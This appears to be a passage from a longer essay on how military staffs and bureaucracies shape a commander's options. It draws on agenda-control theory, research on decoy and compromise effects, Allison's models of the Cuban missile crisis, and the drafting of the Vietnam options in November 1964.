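In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums on public spending. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget and the voters approve or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The superintendent knows what the voters want, faces no rival proposal, and wants the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

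Each voter therefore compares only the proposal and the fallback. Those who want a smaller budget can't hold out for it, because it will never be on the ballot. They will accept any proposal at least as good for them as the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the superintendent ask for more. If the fallback is already as large as the typical (median) voter wants, the superintendent can't get a majority for anything larger.

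One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one so expensive that they all would have preferred something cheaper.

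Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, in which an agency must justify its whole budget instead of starting from last year's. Politicians proposed this to cut spending, but it could raise spending on programmes that nobody is willing to close, because an overworked committee might have to choose between the agency's figure and no funding.

These results follow from the assumptions, so they don't show how often real officials get their way like this. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on its spending in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that spent little in 1916 should later have larger budgets, because their voters faced a worse fallback. They were still developing the test in 1978.

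### The commander who wants 20,000 troops

The same reasoning applies to a single commander. Suppose he wants 20,000 troops and dislikes an excess as much as an equal shortfall. His loss from a force of x thousand is then |x − 20|. The fallback is to send nobody, which gives a loss of 20. The staff wants to send 40,000.

A force of 40,000 also misses the commander's preferred size by 20,000, so he would be indifferent between that and nothing. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, but a careful staff would ask for slightly less. If it offers 38,000 or nothing, he accepts the 38,000, because that misses by only 18,000. The staff gets nearly everything it wanted without telling him anything false.

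Now suppose somebody adds a sound option of 10,000 troops. The decision-maker's ideal is 20,000, so this option misses by 10,000, while the staff's 38,000 misses by 18,000. He takes the low option. To get 38,000 approved, the staff must make the low option look flawed enough to outweigh that 8,000-troop difference, perhaps by arguing that 10,000 soldiers could barely protect their own bases. Otherwise it has to lower its request. A force of 29,000 misses by 9,000 and would just beat the low option, but that is 9,000 fewer troops than the staff would have got if nobody had added the low option.

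If the commander wants g troops and the best smaller alternative is f, he will accept any number up to 2g − f. If he wants 20,000, for example, he will accept up to 40,000 when the alternative is no troops, 30,000 when it is 10,000, and 25,000 when it is 15,000.

An option of 85,000 misses by 65. He would never choose it, and its presence doesn't affect how he ranks the others:

| Options shown, besides sending nobody | Size of each miss, in thousands | What he chooses |
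|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 18 | 38,000 |
| 38,000 and 85,000 | 18 and 65 | 38,000 |
| 10,000 and 38,000 | 10 and 18 | 10,000 |
| 10,000, 38,000 and 85,000 | 10, 18 and 65 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 with a defect as bad as a further miss of 9, and 38,000 | 19 and 18 | 38,000 |
| 10,000 and 29,000 | 10 and 9 | 29,000 |
| 10,000, 20,000 and 38,000 | 10, 0 and 18 | 20,000 |

The result depends on the commander disliking a shortage and an excess equally. If he thinks a shortage is twice as bad, the 10,000 option counts as a miss of 20,000, and he prefers 38,000 even though the low option has no hidden defect. Many commanders probably worry more about having too few soldiers, which helps a staff that wants a large force.

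He also has to be sure that he wants 20,000. If he isn't, he may reasonably take the 85,000 option as a sign that experts think the job needs a big force. If he then raises his own figure to 25,000, the staff's plan for 38,000 is 13,000 away and the 10,000 option is 15,000 away, so he switches to the staff's plan. His inference is reasonable if the staff sincerely considered 85,000, but it misleads him if the staff added that option for effect. A commander who knows which way his staff leans should discount the option, as the decision-maker does in Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice.

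### How a commander differs from a voter

The law sets what voters get if they reject a proposal, but the staff usually tells the commander what will happen if he sends nobody. If he believes this would be as bad as a miss of 30, he will accept anything up to 50,000, so the staff can ask for its full 40,000. The staff may be right about the danger. Romer and Rosenthal likewise say that their superintendent may sincerely believe the schools need the money.

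Unlike the voters, a commander can also send the staff away to write another option. His true fallback is therefore the best plan he could get by waiting, minus the harm done by the delay. Obama had time to wait in 2009, but for the river division's general almost any workable crossing is better than missing the deadline, so his staff has a great deal of agenda control on Tuesday morning.

Agenda control is weaker when more than one group can propose options. If the corps headquarters or a brigade commander proposes a different crossing, the division staff has to beat a real alternative. Romer and Rosenthal thought that groups that wanted lower spending had a similar incentive to compete for the power to propose, but that organising could be expensive.

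### The pull of the middle

An official who adds an 85,000-troop option for a president who already knows what he wants usually hopes that he will avoid the extremes. People tend to choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes, which is called the compromise effect.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this on 372 marketing students at three American universities, who chose among products that differed on two features. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair within two years. Some students saw it between a more reliable model with 8 functions and a less reliable one with 24. Others saw it with models that had 24 and 32 functions, which made it the simplest of the three. Students chose it 48 per cent of the time when it was in the middle and 26 per cent of the time when it was at the end.

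If the students' tastes had been steady, the 16-function calculator's share should have risen in the second list, not fallen. That list left out the 8-function model, so students who most wanted it would have had to settle for 16 functions.

Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle. Nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant, though one of them met only a looser standard.

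In one of the tests, students chose between two calculator batteries after seeing a third that they couldn't have. The 12-hour battery's share rose from 40 to 66 per cent when the unavailable one made it the middle option. So an option may affect the choice even when everyone knows it is impossible. If the effect carried over to military briefings, a president could know that the Pentagon didn't have 85,000 troops to send and still find an option of 40,000 troops more attractive after seeing the larger number.

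Simonson thought that people who can't tell which option they prefer look for the one they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify. When he asked 21 graduate students to think aloud, those who chose the middle option usually talked longer and more often said the choice was difficult. Many explained that they were choosing the compromise.

A commander must answer to his own superior for his choice, so it matters whether having to justify a decision strengthens the compromise effect. The evidence is mixed. Simonson told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to defend them. This strengthened the effect in a pilot study of 147 students but made almost no difference in the main study. In a separate survey, 100 students expected a middle choice to attract less criticism, though not to be easier to justify. Some described people who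 kept choosing the middle as "wishy washy".

### The ferry landing as a decoy

*Ferry* is a worse version of *South* rather than an extreme option, though it still beats *North* on two criteria. In the attraction effect, people tend to choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it, called a decoy, is added. If the effect applies here, including *Ferry* should make *South* more likely to be chosen even if the staff never draws up a matrix.

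Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose between options within each of six categories, which were cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and televisions. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research supported the work under a contract. In one version of the beer problem, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A third beer, the decoy, cost $1.80 and was rated 40, so it was plainly worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

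Hardly anyone chose the decoys, yet adding one raised the share of the option it resembled by an average of 9.2 percentage points. In one striking comparison, a car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. These results break a rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there.

The decoy effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Ninety-three of the students repeated the choices two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers. That is plausible, and it suggests that a commander who has already settled on a plan would be harder to sway.

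Simonson found a larger attraction effect among students who expected to justify their choices. The gap between an option's share with its own decoy and its share with its competitor's decoy was about 17 points wider in this group. The likely reason is that "this one is better than that one" is a safe justification to give a critic whose tastes you don't know. A general can truthfully tell the corps commander that *South* is better than *Ferry* in every way, but that is no reason to prefer *South* to *North*.

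The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In Simonson's data a cheap beer won 31 per cent of choices with no decoy, 43 per cent with a decoy that favoured it, and 19 per cent with one that favoured its competitor. A researcher could report an effect of 12 points by comparing the favourable decoy with no decoy, or 24 points by comparing the two decoys. Castillo points out that earlier studies used the same name for two effects, only one of which violates regularity. The 12-point figure is the relevant one for a staff deciding whether to add *Ferry*, because the alternative is to show the general no decoy.

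### What happened when researchers tried again

By the 2010s the attraction effect had become one of the best-known findings in consumer research. Farmer et al. (2016) list studies that found it in gambles, judgements of shape and planned movements, and in animals and slime mould. But two papers in 2014 raised serious doubts about how often it affects ordinary human choices.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all the successful decoy experiments described every option with numbers. They tested decoys with hotel rooms, fruit, popcorn and drinks that people could see or taste. In one test, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. If anything, the weak grape put people off the normal one, whose share fell from 53 to 39 per cent, though the fall was just short of statistical significance.

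In their clearest experiment, the researchers changed only how they presented the information. They asked 507 people to choose between a 73 per cent chance of winning $197 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $516. Some also saw a decoy with slightly worse odds and a slightly smaller prize than the riskier gamble. The decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share of choices, from 14 to 28 per cent, when the chances were printed as numbers, but raised it only from 24 to 26 per cent when they were shown as shaded parts of a wheel.

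The overall pattern was similar:

| How people learned about the options | Tests with a significant attraction effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
| Numbers, plus a picture or a description in words | 2 of 5 |
| At least one feature that people saw, tasted or read about without a number | 0 of 27 |

Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several published results. In one earlier study, which described restaurants in words, a decoy had raised the target's share from 38 to 61 per cent. When they repeated it with more than twice as many people, the share rose from 47 to 49 per cent. They did reproduce another study's effect with the original materials, which gave quality ratings and explained them in words. When they removed the ratings and kept the words, the effect disappeared.

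In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts gave reliable effects, significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect much smaller.

### Why numbers help a decoy

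When a staff attaches numbers to its options, the commander can easily compare how much each increase in troops would gain. Suppose the staff estimates that 10,000 troops could hold three districts, 38,000 could hold ten and 85,000 could hold twelve. Moving from the low option to the middle one takes 4,000 troops for each extra district, while moving from the middle to the high one takes 23,500. The middle option now looks efficient, although the commander has learned nothing new about whether holding seven more districts justifies using 28,000 more troops.

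Frederick and colleagues discuss this explanation, which comes from earlier work by Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky. It applies only when both sides of the trade are given as numbers. If the staff describes the results as "a fragile hold on the south" and "a firm one", nobody can calculate how much is given up for each district.

A decoy can also stretch the scale on which people compare options. Next to a beer rated 40, the difference between 50 and 70 may seem smaller. But Huber and colleagues found that a more extreme decoy worked no better than a moderate one, so this effect can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain a decoy like watered-down grape drink, which doesn't make the difference between grape and cherry seem any smaller.

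The attraction effect sometimes appears even when options are shown as pictures. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), from the research group Aviz, describes three online experiments that showed options as points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence of the effect and one was inconclusive. People can read a point's position on an axis as an amount, so this fits the idea that the effect requires options that are easy to measure against each other. The shaded wheels fit that idea less well because they also showed amounts, though these may be harder to judge by eye. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) examines the difference between quantitative and qualitative features in pictures, but says it is still unclear why the effect appears only in some domains.

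The researchers who discovered the effect answered their critics in 2014. In a passage quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), they agreed that a decoy will have less influence on someone with clear preferences than on someone choosing among unfamiliar things, where preferences are weak. Crosetto and Gaudeul add that the experiments had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the main options. On this view, many of the failures to find the effect came from giving people choices they already had opinions about. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the effect to people with weak preferences. It also can't easily explain the results with gambles, where the odds and prizes stayed the same and only the display changed.

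The doubts raised in 2014 were about decoys and mostly don't apply to the compromise effect. An 85,000-troop option also differs from *Ferry* because it isn't worse than the 40,000-troop option in every respect. It would presumably hold more ground, so the staff would be relying on the president's dislike of extremes.

### From shoppers to commanders

Experiments that test either effect on military officers or defence officials choosing among operations are hard to find. Frederick and colleagues' list of earlier studies includes choices among job candidates, medicines, and presidential candidates rated on economic and international policy. Voting for a presidential candidate is quite different from choosing a military operation. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested politicians, but their finding about the status quo concerns a different tendency.

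Some features of a briefing should favour a decoy. The staff turns each plan into scores, and the general may be torn between two plans and have to defend his choice. A matrix slide is much closer to the beer problem than to the tasting table. But the slide has five criteria instead of two, and Huber and colleagues expected decoys to work less well when more features made it harder to see that one option was worse than another. The general also sees maps, listens to officers argue and knows a good deal about crossing rivers, and he may have made up his mind early in the briefing.

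Agenda control probably matters more than the compromise and attraction effects. None of the three has been tested directly on commanders, but agenda control requires only that a commander pick the best option available and lose something by waiting for another. Training and experience don't help him choose a plan that nobody has shown him, unless he uses them to think of it himself. The compromise and attraction effects are most likely to matter in close decisions, because they require him to be nearly undecided. Decoys also require him to see the options in a suitable format.

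This also explains the effect of throwaway options more simply. If a staff shows three options out of habit, an 85,000 option takes a place that a 20,000 option might have had. A commander who wants 20,000 then sees 38,000, 85,000 and a low option with an alarming defect, and he chooses 38,000. The high number need not have affected his judgement. Removing it would leave his choice the same, while replacing it with a sound plan for 20,000 would change it.

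## How organizations and bargaining produce military options

A commander may want to send 20,000 troops and never see a sound plan for doing so, even if nobody is hiding one. It may be that no headquarters has prepared for a force of that size, or that two departments each gave up the idea to get something else they wanted. The political scientist Graham Allison set out both explanations in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the best-known study of how governments arrive at their options. The paper applies three models to the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962, after a spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites there. Allison expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971, and revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999.

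### Three ways to explain a blockade

The first model treats the government as one rational person. President Kennedy's advisers, the ExCom, considered doing nothing, putting diplomatic pressure on Moscow, secretly approaching Fidel Castro, invading, bombing the missiles and blockading Cuba. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. These may well be good reasons for choosing the blockade, but they don't explain why the proposed air strike was so large.

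In the second model, which Allison calls organizational process, governments act through large organizations that can do only what they have prepared to do. Hundreds of people can't improvise a complicated operation, so they rehearse routines. Allison compares this to a football team, whose quarterback calls a play that everyone has practised. These routines make up the organization's repertoire. A leader can pick one and make small changes to it, but can't get a new one on short notice. In 1914, according to Allison, Tsar Nicholas II could order full mobilization or none, because the Russian army wasn't organized to mobilize in part.

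Hood (2020) notes in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* that Allison and Zelikow also apply their analysis below the level of national strategy, including to military organizations. Suppose the river division's engineers have always practised bridging beside good roads. They will estimate the time for *North* confidently and the time for *South* cautiously. Because *South* only just makes the deadline, a cautious estimate could lead the staff to screen it out as infeasible, even though no one argued against it.

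The third model, bureaucratic politics, describes bargaining among the people at the top of these organizations. Each has a department to protect, a reputation to keep and a sincere view of what the country needs. The result may be something that none of them wanted. According to Allison, a president wants to keep his options open until the situation is clearer, while the officials below him, who specify most of the alternatives, want to make him confident in one answer.

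Military staffs have a reason to write sets of options in which one stands out. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes a passage from Allison's 1971 book that describes organizations offering "one real alternative framed by two extremes", much like Kissinger's straw men.

### What the Air Force offered

Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike, a quick attack on the missile sites and little else. In Allison's account, they left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and got a plan for a different operation. The plan covered the missile sites, storage depots, airfields and, in deference to the Navy, the Cuban artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. It called for as many as 500 sorties, or flights by individual aircraft. *Are Bureaucracies Important?*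 (Krasner, 1972) puts the number of known missile sites at about 40.

Leaving the extra targets alone was also dangerous, because Soviet-built fighters and bombers in Cuba could have hit Guantánamo or the southeastern United States. But the planners had also classed the missiles as mobile, so some might move before the bombs fell, and they concluded that only extensive bombing would work.

On Sunday 21 October Kennedy, who had tentatively chosen the blockade, asked again about a small strike. General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, told him that it would be no more than 90 per cent effective, and Kennedy kept to the blockade. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that crews would need six days to move and reassemble one of the "mobile" missiles. They worked out a small strike in detail, and it was added to the list of options. Allison calls Sweeney's estimate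 false and thinks it had ruled out the option Kennedy wanted.

Later evidence is more favorable to the Air Force. Allison worked mainly from memoirs, press reports and interviews, and he quoted with approval a scholar who would keep interviews over documents if forced to choose. But the documents turned out to matter a good deal for understanding the air strike option. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and on the recording from 16 October his advisers discuss a strike on the missiles alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea so much that they preferred no military action at all.

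The State Department has since published the notes that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, took at the Sunday meeting. According to them, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the *known* missiles. McNamara noted that these were probably no more than 60 per cent of the missiles on the island. On those figures, a strike that went as well as Taylor hoped would have destroyed about 54 per cent of the total, and knowing that a missile took six days to move would not have helped anyone bomb the ones that hadn't been found.

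So Kennedy probably didn't lose a good option that Sunday. But the military had still made a judgement on his behalf by planning a strike that would leave as little as possible standing. It was up to the president to decide how many surviving missiles to risk, and how many Russians and Cubans to kill to reduce that number, just as it is up to the general to decide how many casualties are acceptable at the river.

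A clearer case of a missing option involves the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove them. But in his 1968 account of the rational model, Allison wrote that President Kennedy would not trade them for the missiles in Cuba because the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions.

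*The Fog of Organizations* (Munson, 2013) draws on the second edition of Allison's book to describe how the government had handled this option. Kennedy had told the State Department to begin discussing withdrawal with Turkey. The department instead pursued its long-favoured plan to replace missiles based in particular countries with a deterrent shared across NATO. That would have taken years, and the diplomats never raised the immediate question of withdrawal with the Turks. When Khrushchev publicly proposed a trade, Kennedy was angry to find that nobody had prepared for one.

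### What the Navy supplied

McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, pressed for a blockade in the ExCom, but the Navy worked out most of the details. The ExCom distinguished between stopping offensive weapons, all arms, and all strategic goods including fuel, and left the rest to the Navy, which had a plan ready. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, explained that his ships would signal an approaching vessel to stop, fire across its bow if it didn't, and then fire into its rudder to cripple it without sinking it.

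Kennedy could therefore have a blockade within days, but the Navy's procedures for it didn't quite suit him. He wanted to give Khrushchev time to think, while the Navy wanted to stop ships effectively without politicians interfering. When McNamara asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and said it was all in there.

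Allison also suspected that the Navy had ignored Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. He relied partly on a calculation from the first boarding of a ship, which seemed to put an American destroyer on the Navy's original line, 500 miles out. But Krasner describes the order as moving the line in from 800 miles to 500, which would mean the destroyer was where Kennedy wanted it.

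### How six options became two

The Air Force and the Navy worked out the details of the options in the Cuban missile crisis, but bargaining among Kennedy's advisers did more to decide which ones stayed under consideration. Some had little chance even before the crisis began. In September, under attack from Republicans before the congressional elections, Kennedy had denied that there were offensive missiles in Cuba and promised to act if any appeared, which made it hard for him to do nothing later.

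McNamara at first argued for doing little, because he thought a missile in Cuba was no more deadly than one in the Soviet Union. When he saw that President Kennedy wanted a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds. At an early meeting he wrote that he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese leader, had felt while planning Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and close adviser, joined them.

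On Wednesday, President Kennedy flew to Connecticut to keep a campaign engagement so that the Russians wouldn't suspect anything. By the time he returned, the three men he trusted most were on the same side. His brother and Sorensen met him at the airport with a four-page memorandum on the disagreements so far. Its strongest argument was that an air strike couldn't be surgical. Supporters of a strike included the Joint Chiefs and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Allison thinks that who these supporters were influenced Kennedy more than how they argued.

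At the meeting on Saturday, two officials presented the blockade and a third presented the air strike. Gilpatric then told Kennedy that the choice was between "a limited action and unlimited action". A small strike would have come between the two, but no one was proposing it. Kennedy agreed with Gilpatric but wanted to ask the Air Force about a small strike one last time, so Sweeney came to see him on Sunday.

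Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* describes a 1972 argument by Allison and Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under Johnson and in the White House under Nixon. They argued that when senior officials bargain, they care mainly about the health of their organizations, which depends on keeping their influence, fulfilling their missions and getting the capabilities they need. Such officials will tend to prefer options that give their own people something important to do.

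Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) lists ways officials use information to get the decision they want. They may, for example, report only the facts that support their position or request a study from people who are likely to reach the conclusion they favor, and neither requires lying. A river staff that wants *North* could ask for an assessment from the intelligence officer who already believes that one enemy battalion is at half strength.

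### Who compares what

Officials can also narrow the options without bargaining or slanting facts. The political scientist Thomas Hammond argued in 1986 that an organization's structure works like an agenda, because it determines which options people compare at each level before their superior sees the result.

Suppose the river division has two planning cells, and each sends the general one plan. From best to worst, the general would rank the three crossings *South*, *Air*, *North*, but he hasn't seen them yet. The operations officer ranks them *North*, *South*, *Air*. If the cells divide the work into ground and air plans, the operations officer compares *North* with *South* and sends up *North*. The other cell sends up *Air*, which the general chooses over *North*. If the cells instead divide the work into quick and slow plans, the operations officer compares *North* with *Air* and again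 sends up *North*. The other cell sends up *South*, which the general chooses over *North*.

The officers, their preferences and the facts are the same in both cases. Under the first arrangement, the general gets his second choice only because *South* lost to *North* in a comparison he didn't see. This form of agenda control can happen without anyone intending it, since the chief of staff may have divided the work according to which officers had desks free.

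In Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force ruled out a small strike without studying it in detail, which left the ExCom to weigh a large one against the blockade. If civilian experts had worked on the strike in the first week, the ExCom could have compared a small strike with the blockade. Sending every option to the commander would avoid this problem, but he would then have to do all the reading that the staff exists to spare him.

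### How much the president controls

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, thought this account excused presidents too easily. A president has more power than the other bargainers because he appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them, influences their budgets and decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy's office did not entitle him to a part in the missile crisis deliberations, but he was included because his brother, the president, wanted him there. A president who takes an interest in a problem can demand more alternatives, ask several departments for proposals, or build his own staff to produce them, as Nixon did.

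Krasner also denied that officials' jobs predict their views. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the secretary of defense was among the most cautious of the president's advisers, and Acheson had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to an organization.

He doubted that the Air Force's estimate had been decisive. McNamara and Robert Kennedy would probably have opposed a strike even if it had seemed likely to succeed. A blockade was the prudent first step because the president could still bomb the missiles if it failed. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the president might not have believed a more confident estimate.

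Krasner also noticed that the United States flew 20 high-altitude missions over Cuba before Kennedy announced the blockade and 85 low-level missions afterwards. He took this as a sign that analysts weren't sure they had found every missile, and McNamara's notes support his interpretation.

Krasner thought the most important decision was Kennedy's choice to rule out both diplomacy and inaction. Kennedy chose this because of his own values, and someone else in his place could have decided differently. Krasner argued that if leaders can blame the bureaucracy for what they do, voters have no reason to punish them for it.

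Krasner is probably right about the choice between broad kinds of action, but his argument is less convincing about what goes into each option. He accepts that some options never reach the president, but blames this on leaders who aren't paying attention. Kennedy gave the Cuban missile crisis nearly all his time and kept asking about a small strike, yet he still had to take the Air Force's word for what its aircraft could do. Krasner also acknowledges that a president in a crisis may have to accept options that he could have changed with more time. Other commanders have fewer remedies than a president, such as the river division's general, who can't appoint a new operations officer before Thursday.

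### Are the models clear enough to test?

Bendor and Hammond objected to the models themselves. They sorted models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker, several with the same goals, or several with conflicting goals; whether the decision-makers are perfectly rational; and whether they have complete information. This gives twelve possible kinds of model.

Allison's rational model is of the simplest kind, with one perfectly rational and fully informed decision-maker. Bendor and Hammond thought it much too simple, because uncertainty about what the other side wants and can do is central to international relations.

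Allison's other two models are harder to classify. The organizational model seems to describe people of limited rationality following simple rules, but Allison also writes of organizations with conflicting aims. The political model seems to describe shrewd bargainers, but he also includes people who are overloaded and misunderstand each other. Both models could therefore describe several poorly informed people with limited rationality and conflicting goals, in which case it isn't clear how they differ.

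The organizational and bargaining models can be hard to tell apart. Allison presents the Air Force's plan as the product of organizational routine, but adding the artillery at Guantánamo to the target list to please another service looks more like a bargain. If either model can explain those targets, they aren't evidence for one model over the other.

Bendor and Hammond also argued that many of Allison's predictions were only loosely connected to his assumptions, and that several in the organizational model were logically wrong. The idea that fixed routines mean few options illustrates the problem. As Krasner pointed out, leaders can break a programme into its parts and recombine them. The Air Force's plan covered four groups of targets, so there were 14 possible strikes that hit some groups and spared others. Fixed routines can't fully explain why the ExCom was offered so few of these, because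 someone also had to decide that the rest weren't worth presenting.

Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition left some of the conceptual problems unresolved and still failed to explain the crisis.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use the models to predict decisions. They do less to weaken the more modest claim that leaders depend on organizations to tell them what is possible, and that these organizations find some options much easier to prepare than others. Bendor and Hammond thought Allison's first instincts were on the right track. Munson, a retired Marine officer, suspected that something similar had happened when President Obama asked what could be done about the war in Syria. The Defense Department could offer neat briefings on what it could do that night, while diplomacy was messier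 and no single organization could present it as a ready option. Munson acknowledged in 2013 that the history of those decisions was far from written.

### Guidance first or options first

A president who wants a wider range of options usually has to ask for it. Even then, progress may stall because planners want goals before they build options, while the president wants options before he sets goals. Davidson and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". If the planners go ahead without guidance, they have to guess the goal, and the president may not learn what they guessed until he sees the plan.

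The route a request takes can narrow the options further. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, often passes a White House request for options to the command responsible for the region. Civilians in the Pentagon then review the command's plan, which can add weeks or months. White House officials are tempted to save time by going straight to the regional command, but the president may then get one commander's view without learning which troops are available or what other regions would have to give up.

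Officials also have a reason to settle their differences before going to the White House. A former senior Pentagon official told Davidson and colleagues that the defense secretary's civilian staff and the Joint Staff have two votes there if they agree, and cancel each other out if they don't. But if they agree in advance, the president may never hear about the option that one side gave up. The interagency working group that drafted the Vietnam options in November 1964 also did much of its arguing before President Johnson saw the results.

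Davidson and colleagues want the two sides to talk earlier and more often. The president could name a provisional goal, see a few rough options with their likely costs, and then change the goal before anyone plans in detail. However, officers would have to show him figures they don't yet trust, and a rough estimate of 20,000 troops can easily be taken as a promise. Still, rough answers can be enough to show whether an idea is worth pursuing. If Kennedy had received one page about the small air strike by the first Wednesday, with a guess at how many missiles hadn't been found, he might not have needed to keep asking about it until Sunday.

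## The Vietnam options of November 1964

On the night of 31 October 1964, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa, near Saigon, and killed four servicemen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb North Vietnam in reply, as did Maxwell Taylor, their former chairman, who had become ambassador to South Vietnam that summer. President Lyndon Johnson was days away from an election and decided not to retaliate. Instead he appointed an interagency working group of the National Security Council to review the whole policy on Vietnam. The group first met on 3 November, the day he won the election.

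*Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011), a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, lists the group's members. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs, chaired it. Marshall Green, Michael Forrestal and Robert Johnson also came from the State Department. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, represented the Pentagon's civilians. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin represented the Joint Chiefs, and Harold Ford represented the CIA.

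The group was to study the courses of action open to the United States in Southeast Asia and report to the "principals", who would choose among them and make a recommendation to President Johnson. The principals included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and his deputy George Ball; Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; John McCone, the director of the CIA; General Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother.

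The group split its work into seven tasks. William Bundy was responsible for the paper on American objectives and, jointly with McNaughton's office, for the paper on options. The task list already specified three options.

### Five options become three

Officials had written longer lists of options in October. On the 5th, Ball sent his colleagues a long memorandum with four options. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises them as continuing the present course, taking over the war, mounting an air offensive against the North, and working for a political settlement. William Bundy later wrote that Johnson had asked for this paper at a meeting on 3 October, but neither the president's diary nor Rusk's appointment book mentions the meeting.

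Bundy circulated his own paper on 19 October, with "all the apparent heresies" he could think of. It had five options:

- continue present policies indefinitely
- put systematic military pressure on North Vietnam
- continue, but wink at negotiations among the Vietnamese themselves
- continue, but take the initiative in negotiating
- continue, but add a believable threat of force and then negotiate

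Both papers became part of the working group's material on 7 November. Bundy's first two options became Options A and B, and his fifth closely resembles Option C. The new list left out his other two, in which the United States would have allowed or started talks without first adding military pressure. It also left out Ball's political settlement as a separate choice.

The three that remained then changed during November:

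| Option | As first drafted | By late November |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks. Refuse talks until the North accepts American terms. | An "extended" version adds light attacks on the North. |
| B | Bomb the North systematically and more and more heavily until it complies. Negotiate eventually, but keep bombing during the talks. | The bombing is faster and less flexible, and talks are in effect ruled out. |
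| C | Add milder attacks, mainly on infiltration routes, and offer to negotiate. Stop the attacks once talks begin. | The attacks are stronger and hit more kinds of target. The United States opens by demanding everything it wants. |

Option C relied on graduated pressure, which means using a little force, threatening more, and leaving the enemy time to give in. Its supporters hoped that North Vietnam's leaders would settle to avoid further damage, which could work only if those leaders feared that damage more than they wanted to win.

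The intelligence officers who advised the group doubted that bombing the North would succeed. They thought Hanoi was willing to suffer some damage in a test of wills, and that most Communist strength in the South came from the South itself. Mustin called this too "negative". He argued that bombing could succeed by cutting the supplies that reached the guerrillas, whatever Hanoi's leaders felt. The group gave more weight to physical damage in its final assessment, but was still not very hopeful.

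### The fallback positions

Since March the official objective had been an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam. Bundy's early drafts also described a fallback, in which the United States would hold the situation together long enough to strengthen other parts of Asia, do enough to protect its reputation as an ally, and make clear that any failure was due to special local conditions. In the draft of 8 November he warned that nobody could guarantee the official objective without being ready to defeat North Vietnam and probably China. He wanted the government to consider how much risk and loss South Vietnam was worth.

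Mustin objected strongly that the Joint Chiefs saw no alternative to holding South Vietnam. He dismissed Bundy's list of the country's special weaknesses as "sour grapes" and said that a resolute United States could cure the South's lack of will. The group kept the wording of the fallback objectives but changed their purpose. Its final paper discussed only the "drawbacks" of accepting them and no longer mentioned the costs and risks of pursuing the official objective. The Joint Chiefs still refused to endorse the paper, because it called the domino theory (that neighbouring countries would fall one after another) over-simplified.

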